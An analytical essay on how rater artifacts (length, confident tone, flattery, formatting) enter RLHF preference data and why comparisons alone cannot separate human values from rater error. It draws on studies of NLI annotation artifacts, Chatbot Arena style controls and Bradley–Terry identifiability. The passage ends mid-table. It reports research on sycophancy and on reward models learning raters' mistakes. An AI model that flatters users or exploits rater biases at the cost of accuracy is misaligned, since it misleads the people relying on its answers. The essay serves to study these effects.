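# Rater Artifacts in Human Preference Data and the Learning of Human Values

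## Preference comparisons, dataset artifacts and natural abstractions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system being trained then learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and it remains one of several stages developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

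People often describe what a system learns this way as human preferences, or even human values. This description can mislead, because raters respond to more than the merits of an answer. Length, a confident tone, flattery and tidy formatting can all sway them. A model that picks up on these surface features (properties that can vary while the content stays the same) may predict raters' choices well without tracking anything people care about. A *rater artifact* is a regularity in the data that comes from how raters judge or how they were asked, rather than from what they value.

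### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's choices between answers and fit a *reward model* to those choices. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the *policy*, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

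Human preference data consists of *preference comparisons*, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected them in its early work on its Claude models. Crowdworkers talked with the model, saw two possible responses at each of its turns, and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic told them explicitly that "lying isn't helpful". The workers could mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert points out that only the direction of the choice was used to train the reward model. The resulting record doesn't include the reason for the choice, and it doesn't establish that the chosen response was good. A rater who sees two wrong answers still has to pick one, and the less wrong answer enters the dataset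 as "chosen".

A dataset's *rater pool* is the people whose choices make up the dataset, together with their instructions and working conditions. According to Lambert, professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models. He lists as an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score *r* and makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

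P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. In training, it scores a chosen and a rejected response, and the training procedure adjusts it to lower the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model puts the chosen response two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13 and the model changes little. If it puts the rejected response two points ahead, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. Over the whole dataset, this amounts to maximum-likelihood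 estimation, which looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. Any property of a response that helps predict the choice therefore helps lower the loss, whatever the reason it is predictive.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as follows:

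maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy, and π_ref the model at the start of this step. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

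The penalty limits drift, but it does not protect against a small bias in the scores. In the exact solution to the objective, which Rafailov and colleagues derive, the policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose that β is 0.1, that two responses start out equally likely, and that one of them scores 0.23 points higher. Under Bradley–Terry that gap corresponds to raters who chose it 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The optimal policy produces it ten times as often as the other. (Real training runs only approach this optimum, and a larger β softens the effect.)

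Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO inverts the same solution, which gives the best policy for a reward, to find the reward for which a given policy would be best, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when developers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, so they can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO still uses the same comparisons, including any artifacts in them.

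### Annotation artifacts

Researchers working on natural language inference ran into a related problem before chatbots made RLHF famous. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) is definitely true, might be true or is definitely false, given another sentence (the premise). To build two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label.

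Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against baselines of about 35%. One would expect scores close to the baselines, since the label describes a relation between two sentences and the classifier saw only one of them.

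This is probably because the workers had found quick ways to write hypotheses. One premise in SNLI reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the contradiction, a worker wrote that a woman is *not* taking money for her sticks, and for the neutral sentence, that she sells them to help provide for her family. Across the dataset, negation was associated with contradiction, and invented purposes with neutrality. Using a vaguer word, such as "animal" for "dog", was associated with entailment. Length also helped predict the label, since neutral hypotheses had a median of nine words while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions. The worked example in SNLI's guidelines turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words were later among the most typical of entailed hypotheses.

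Models that were given the premise relied on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of the three models they tested scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) summarises 2018 results from Poliak and colleagues, who found that hypothesis-only models beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets.

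Deleting the easy examples is a poor remedy. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, which replaces the old artifact with a new one. Gururangan and colleagues also stress that an artifact doesn't make any single example incorrect. The sentence about the woman who is not taking money does contradict its premise, and the problem is the skewed mix of examples.

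Preference data can also go wrong through its labels. The inference workers' habits entered through the sentences they wrote, but in a preference comparison a model normally writes both responses, so the rater's habits enter through the choice between them. Longer responses might win because they happen to be better more often, which would be a skew like SNLI's, but they might also win when they are worse.

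### Real patterns and natural abstractions

The link between "not" and contradiction is a real pattern by the criterion the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett considers how to send someone a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot always works, but takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the repeating sequence in each of the ten rows (ten black dots, then ten white, and so on) and list the exceptions. If the dots are pure noise, no shorter message will work. For Dennett, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

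The SNLI artifact is a real pattern in the dataset, because it lets us encode the labels in fewer bits. Listing a label takes about 1.58 bits when three labels are equally common. If the receiver already has the hypotheses and a classifier that is right 67% of the time, it takes about 1.25 bits. On a large enough dataset, the total reduction exceeds the bits needed to send the classifier. But the dataset doesn't support the broader claim that English sentences with "not" in them tend to contradict whatever came before. It supports that claim only for sentences that crowd workers wrote to order under this protocol.

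McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes further than Dennett. He finds two tests in Dennett's article, compression and better-than-chance prediction of new data, and argues that neither can separate patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that do not. In his view, every pattern in a dataset is a trace of some cause, and what one project treats as noise is signal for another. That seems to make the word "real" almost uninformative. But one can doubt the general thesis and still accept it for artifacts, which plainly do have causes, such as workers saving effort or an example in a set of guidelines. The question to ask about a regularity in preference data is what produced it, and compressing the data does not answer that.

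Dennett accepts that different observers may find different patterns in the same data. A *natural abstraction* is a concept on which they would largely agree. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* explains the idea with the concept "tree". A full physical description of a tree would include the position of every molecule, but almost none of that affects anything far away, because the noise of everything in between wipes it out. "Tree" summarises the part that still matters at a distance, and the summary stays much the same whichever distant thing one wants to predict. A learner with limited capacity therefore has reason to form the concept, and Wentworth points out that neural networks with quite different designs and training data do develop simple internal representations of it. He thought human values were probably a natural abstraction too, hence the hope that a capable learner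 might find them in data on its own.

### What people value, what raters choose, what the model scores

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. One response is short, correct and open about what is uncertain. The other is long, confident and wrong on a detail that matters. The short response is *what people value*, meaning the one they would want to have received. *What the rater pool chooses* may differ. Suppose raters with a few minutes per item and no pharmacist to ask pick the long response 60% of the time. *What the reward model scores* depends on how well it fits these raters, and a good fit will put the long response about 0.4 points ahead.

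A reward model can mispredict its raters' choices because the data are sparse or because the Bradley–Terry assumption is too simple. More comparisons from the same raters will help with sparse data, but they will not close the gap between what raters choose and what people value. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), a review of the method's origins, lists as a presumption of the whole approach the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, split this presumption into three parts: that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept that the first two plausibly hold when one response is clearly better, but doubt them for contested or value-laden questions, where people often form an opinion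 on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters also changes whose views remain, so the figure does not isolate error, but it does show how much a "human" verdict can depend on which raters are included.

Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same pool of raters but were not used in training. The test counts how often the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Because it compares the model's scores only with the raters' choices, and not with what people value, it cannot detect this kind of problem by itself.

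Raters might pick the longer response in 650 of 1,000 held-out pairs because people value thoroughness and the raters reported this faithfully, or because people are indifferent to length and the raters used it as a quick sign of effort. In either case, the records could be identical, and a model that always prefers the longer response would agree with the raters 65% of the time.

Held-out accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose raters choose the more valuable response in 80 pairs out of 100, and length misleads them in the other 20. A model that tracked value perfectly would score 80%, while one that had also learned when length misleads raters could score 100%. Dennett describes two gamblers in a similar position. Jones bets on a simple pattern and treats the rest as noise, while Brown has found a further pattern in that noise and makes fewer mistakes. Both get rich,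 but a developer who selects reward models by held-out accuracy will choose the model that, like Brown, has learned the further pattern, which here is the raters' errors.

Gururangan and colleagues could identify the shortcut in SNLI because the label is defined by the hypothesis's relation to the premise, so a classifier without access to the premise should not have scored 67%. There is no similar definition of how much length should count in a good answer, and sometimes a longer answer is better because it is longer.

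## How length, tone and format enter raters' judgments

### Choices without a settled preference

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, and on several issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters give non-attitudes too. Someone scoring a chatbot's reply to "Hello" has little basis for preferring one number to another but must still choose one.

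In other cases the rater does care about something in the response but has no settled opinion of it, and forms one on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply looks balanced to someone thinking about fairness but evasive to someone who wanted an answer. Psychologists have found many such effects. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

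Raters with firm preferences can also understand the question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the difference. In the pooled data they will seem to disagree about which response is better, when they have partly answered different questions.

The Kanye West ratings come from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points, and one person gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Based on their own reading, they attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences that the rater made up on the spot. They selected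 these cases for their large gaps, so the proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

In PluriHarms, the other dataset Ghafouri and colleagues studied, 100 people in the United States scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts accurately and helpfully. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that they considered paraphrases. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

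Also in PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. In their abstract, they describe this gap as the amount by which filtering shifts the mean rating, but if the groups are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

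The measure may also pick out some careful ratings, because prompts on the same topic can differ a great deal in how harmful they are. A rater who gives a low score to a question about preventing self-harm and a high score to a request for methods will vary more within the topic than a rater who gives both a high score. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have drawn finer distinctions, which would also help to explain why they looked more permissive. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were considerably more accurate than predictions of the consensus. Tailoring would have helped little if people's scores were mostly noise.

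These are all ratings, not pairwise choices. A rater who scores inconsistently might still reliably choose a friendly greeting over a rude one, so the rates of inconsistency do not apply to preference comparisons. But comparisons have a different problem, because the rater has to choose even when both responses are fine.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses each had approval from two or more of the three people. Participants approved 65% of the responses they saw, so one would expect roughly this result by chance, and it isn't evidence of rival camps. It does suggest that people would often be content with either of two responses. If they have to pick one, a small, easily noticed difference may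 well decide their choice.

### Confident tone

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing how confidently someone states it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confidence makes raters miss errors. They had five language models answer "how to" questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. They instructed the models to write some responses authoritatively and persuasively, and others cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Raters could not see these instructions. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error.

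The table gives the share of responses in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The crowdworkers reported errors in cautious responses at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive responses at about an eleventh of the researchers' rate. They were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but may not have had time to do much of this. They earned 60 pence per pair of responses, and median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes to check each pair for seven kinds of error.

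The ideal test of tone would use a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one surface feature. Hosking and colleagues did not have such pairs, because the models wrote new text under each instruction. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Many were refusals, which the researchers left out of these figures. They also acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. Still, differences in content can't easily explain why the crowdworkers found fewer errors in the responses that contained more of them.

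Complicated language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of responses written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in technical language, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both, but the technical responses did contain fewer.

The overall quality scores are harder to interpret. They correlated strongly with how assertive a response seemed (0.68), but this might be because good responses tend to sound assured. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded much. We can't tell which from the scores, but I think most people would mind, at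 least when they plan to use the answer.

Two further results suggest that raters do not judge accuracy in isolation. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these responses as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Apparently a poor overall impression made them suspect errors. Raters who had first gone through a list of possible errors also gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who never saw the list. How much accuracy counts in a dataset therefore depends partly on what the raters did just before scoring.

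Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, created answers with deliberate flaws and found that evaluators rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. As a remedy, they had evaluators score accuracy separately from language and other qualities. This improved the judgments of language models acting as raters but brought no significant improvement for crowdworkers.

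### Agreement and flattery

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether crowdworkers preferred it in helpfulness comparisons collected by Anthropic. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these labels. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

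Responses that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences were more likely to win, other things being equal. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but an edge of that size was enough to produce the tenfold difference in the earlier example of an optimal policy.

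It is less clear that the raters were making a mistake. The feature combines matching a user's beliefs with matching their preferences, and matching preferences is often simply helpful. For example, a vegetarian recipe is a better answer for someone who mentions being vegetarian, and it doesn't flatter them. The raters had also talked with the model themselves, so they were well placed to know what they had wanted.

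A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to isolating error. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of responses, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, defined as those that the model Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true.

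These crowdworkers were not the user in the conversation, so the false response more likely persuaded some of them than appealed to a wish to hear their own views confirmed. It was especially convincing because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. We can therefore infer little from this result about how often raters meet such convincing falsehoods, but it does show that raters can reward sycophancy even when it doesn't flatter them.

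Flattery matters more when people ask for advice about their own lives. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*) found that even one interaction with a sycophantic system made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or did not, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

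In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. They became more certain that they were in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one in the second, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about 1.3 and 0.5 points. The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person less often, which makes it hard for readers to mark them down for neglecting that person's point of view.

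Each participant saw only one kind of response, so these are again ratings, not choices between responses. Someone who saw both side by side might notice that the more supportive one left the other person out, and its advantage might shrink. The advantage might also grow if the contrast made the less supportive response seem cold.

### Length and formatting

The largest public record of choices between responses comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes. In 2024 its operators tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked higher than many people's experience suggested it should, and Claude lower. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) controlled for length and for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold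 text and lists. The ranking changed, and they concluded that style had a strong effect on models' positions.

A control of this kind adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, it looks like this:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · d)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, and γ is a weight fitted to all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts A 0.2 points ahead. But if A wins only half the time when the two answers are equally long, the controlled version puts the models level and attributes A's lead to length. It can do this because lengths vary from vote to vote, so the fit can compare A's win rate when its answer is longer with its win rate when its answer is shorter.

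The list of controls has since grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji count and how positive or negative an answer sounds, after newer models on the site had become noticeably more emotionally expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking, controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Loading time isn't a property of the response, though a user might reasonably care about it.

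None of these controls can establish that style caused the votes. Arena (formerly LMArena) notes about its own analysis that a positive tone may go together with better answers. The same could be true of length. If models write more when they have more to say, part of the measured effect of length is due to content.

Even where length sways voters, they may want longer answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this depends on the question. They think users want detail when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but that a short answer will do when they ask what gives garlic its spice. (Some users might also want the explanation for a five-year-old to be short.) In their view, removing the influence of length from every score discards part of what people want.

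The argument is plausible, but their main evidence for it is weak. To separate the two kinds of question, they put a comparison in a "length-sensitive" group if the rater chose the longer response and in a "length-neutral" group if the rater chose the shorter one. They did not ask anyone what length they wanted, and raters who chose by tossing a coin would also have produced both groups.

In a second, more informative analysis, Bu and colleagues compared forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and found that the link between length and people's ratings was stronger in some than in others. Real differences in what people want would produce this pattern, but so might differences in how easily they can check an answer. A reader who can't assess a legal argument may judge it by how thorough it looks.

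Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only up to a point, after which responses became repetitive. This pattern is expected if people want enough information without padding. Formatting probably works similarly. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe but would be out of place in a letter of condolence.

### When a preference counts as an artifact

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference stays the same over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes. These four signs help identify non-attitudes, but an artifact can show them too. A rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy will probably do so again next month, under different instructions, and when deciding whom to believe outside the task.

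A more direct test is whether the rater would keep the preference after checking the facts, taking more time, or learning what had driven the choice. If not, the preference is an artifact. None of the studies above ran this test in full, so applying it to their results involves some guesswork.

Confident tone is the easiest case for judging whether raters would keep a preference on reflection. A rater who picks a long, confident but wrong answer about two medicines does so because it seems right, and would presumably change their choice once a pharmacist pointed out the error. The same goes for a rater persuaded by a defence of a misconception. Whether a preference for length would last depends on the rater's reason for it. Someone who used length as a quick sign of effort would no longer need it after reading both responses closely, while someone who wanted the detail would still want it.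 A preference for formatting may also last, since a rater who learns that numbered steps decided their choice may well reply that they were planning to follow the steps.

The test is less clear for flattery. When someone asks about a quarrel with a friend, checking the facts may settle little. If they learned that a response had simply taken their side, some people would be embarrassed and disown their rating, while others would say they had wanted comfort. Both reactions could be sincere. A preference for comfort that survives the test may still be bad for the friend who never gets an apology, but that is an objection to the person's values, not evidence that the rating was an inaccurate measure of them.

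It is also unclear how much more time the rater should have. Many users want an answer within a minute, and a response that seems better only after an hour of study is not better for them. If a rater has no settled view, extra time may create a new preference instead of uncovering an old one. Going through a list of errors made raters weigh errors more heavily, but it may have reminded them of something they already cared about, which seems likely for false statements. For the question about Kanye West, it is hard to say which of the two scores more reflection would have favoured, if either.

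It is hard to tell raters what drove their choices, because they don't reliably know themselves. Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking raters to justify their ratings would fully reveal their biases. Statistical controls like Chatbot Arena's estimate an average effect over many votes, which is not enough to tell a particular voter why they preferred a particular answer.

Finally, the test applies to individual choices, while a rater artifact is a pattern across many choices. Such a pattern can be partly an artifact and partly what raters really want. Suppose raters choose the longer response in 650 of 1,000 pairs. After checking the facts and taking more time, they switch to the shorter response in 70 of those pairs and to the longer one in 20 of the other 350, which leaves 600 pairs where they favour the longer response. By this test they do prefer longer responses, and the artifact is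 the extra 5 percentage points in their original choices.

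## Why comparisons alone cannot separate values from rater error

In the example of the 650 pairs, we can measure the artifact because the raters judge every pair twice, once quickly and once after checking the facts. Preference datasets usually contain only the quick judgment. Even from a very large number of quick judgments, we cannot infer what raters would choose after checking the facts without an assumption about the raters that cannot be derived from the comparisons.

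### What the Bradley–Terry model identifies

In statistics, data *identify* a quantity if only one value of it would fit an unlimited amount of such data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons identify the difference between two responses' scores, which equals the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) of choosing one over the other. Combining these differences puts all the responses to one prompt on a single scale, but it does not connect the scales of different prompts, so a poem that scores 3 may be better than a recipe, written for another prompt, that scores 5.

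Scores can fit the comparisons exactly only if the comparisons are consistent with each other. If A is one point ahead of B, and B one point ahead of C, then raters should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no scores fit all three results. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, as long as comparisons connect all the responses and no choice is unanimous, exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, such as A to B to C and back to A. In votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, Xing found more inconsistency than chance would explain, so scores can at best approximate those votes.

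The Bradley–Terry model also infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan finds it strange that one could learn exactly how much someone prefers A from how often they mistakenly pick B. Emmons, who has used the assumption in his own research, agrees that it is generous. Even if the assumption held and unlimited data gave developers the rater pool's exact scores, they would still not know how much of each score reflects what people value.

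### Value plus error

We can write the score *s* of a response as the sum of two parts, its value *v* and the raters' error *e*:

s(x, y) = v(x, y) + e(x, y)

Here *v* is what the response is really worth to people, and *e* is what raters mistakenly add or subtract, for example because it sounds confident. The predicted choice depends only on the sums:

P(A over B) = σ((v_A + e_A) − (v_B + e_B))

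If we add any function *h* of the prompt and response to *v* and subtract it from *e*, their sum stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. The old and new splits therefore fit the data equally well, no matter how many comparisons we collect.

In the earlier example about two medicines, raters chose the long, confident, wrong response over the short one 60% of the time, which puts it about 0.4 points ahead. The long response could be worth 1 point less than the short one, with raters overrating it by 1.4. It could also be worth 0.4 points more, with no rater error, or 3 points more, with raters underrating it by 2.6. We can rule out the last two only because we already know that the long response is wrong.

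Adding more raters cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about distressed raters working under the same conditions, but uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements.

Checking the scores for consistency doesn't help either. Suppose raters give every response with a numbered list a bonus of half a point. These bonuses cancel around any cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Xing points out that a perfectly fitting score can therefore include a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers, and that this preference reverses the ranking of two responses whenever the difference in bonus is larger than the difference in value.

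Limited attention causes a further ambiguity. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value a rater would see on careful reflection, β is how much attention the rater gives that difference, and η is any influence on the choice unrelated to value. If η is zero, raters choose the better response 55% of the time both when they barely notice a difference of 2 points (β = 0.1) and when they fully notice a difference of 0.2 points (β = 1). A nearly even vote can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. Xing proves that comparisons cannot separate η, β and Δ without further restrictions.

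### Planners and rewards

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior will not reveal what they want.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person with two components. A reward function R specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner* p turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases, limitations and skill. The person's behaviour π is the action they take in each situation, and a pair (p, R) explains it when p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

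Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. A system that tries to act on the person's behalf could thus serve them badly. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong apply a preference for simplicity by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then construct three degenerate pairs that all explain the behaviour exactly. The last column shows each pair applied to a rater.

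| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for every action | Values nothing and chooses mechanically |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | Wants exactly what they choose and never errs |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | Dislikes whatever they choose and always errs |

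All three degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible explanation. Applying p to R in any pair that explains the behaviour produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each degenerate pair requires only a few instructions beyond those for π, so the true pair can be at most slightly simpler than these three.

A similar trick reverses the values attributed to the person. If we change the sign of every reward in the true pair (p, R) and use a planner that changes the signs back before applying p, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to believe that the person wants R rather than −R.

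The proof assumes a programming language in which operations like changing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Mindermann and Armstrong also suspect that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is only a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity couldn't single out the true pair even if it were as simple as the degenerate ones.

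Their proof concerns definite actions, whereas raters choose with some probability. Still, the three pairs have close counterparts among the ways to split the score s into value v and error e: v = 0 and e = s; v = s and e = 0; or v = −s and e = 2s. Each of these can be computed from the score in one step, but finding the true split requires knowing which parts of the score are mistakes. Developers who treat a reward model's score as a measure of value have in effect chosen v = s.

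People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The test in the previous section, whether a rater would keep a preference after checking the facts, relies on such an assumption. If a rater changes their choice when a pharmacist corrects them, this is one more piece of behaviour, and someone could insist that the rater was right before and is now too deferential to pharmacists. Hardly anyone would, so the assumption seems safe, and it settles a great many cases. The result is therefore less hopeless than it first appears. (If human values are a natural abstraction, as Wentworth thought probable, that might supply another such assumption.)

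### Pooling raters with different aims

The discussion so far has assumed that the rater pool has one set of values and one set of errors. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when this assumption fails. It defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed, or a lapse of attention. In one of its examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most customers a little time but seriously harms a few.

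Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if developers fit Bradley–Terry scores to such data, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up, the scores rank responses by their *Borda count*. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. It can disagree with a ranking by average value, as in this example adapted from their proof, with 100 raters and three responses:

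| Response | Value to 60 raters | Value to 30 raters | Value to 10 raters | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

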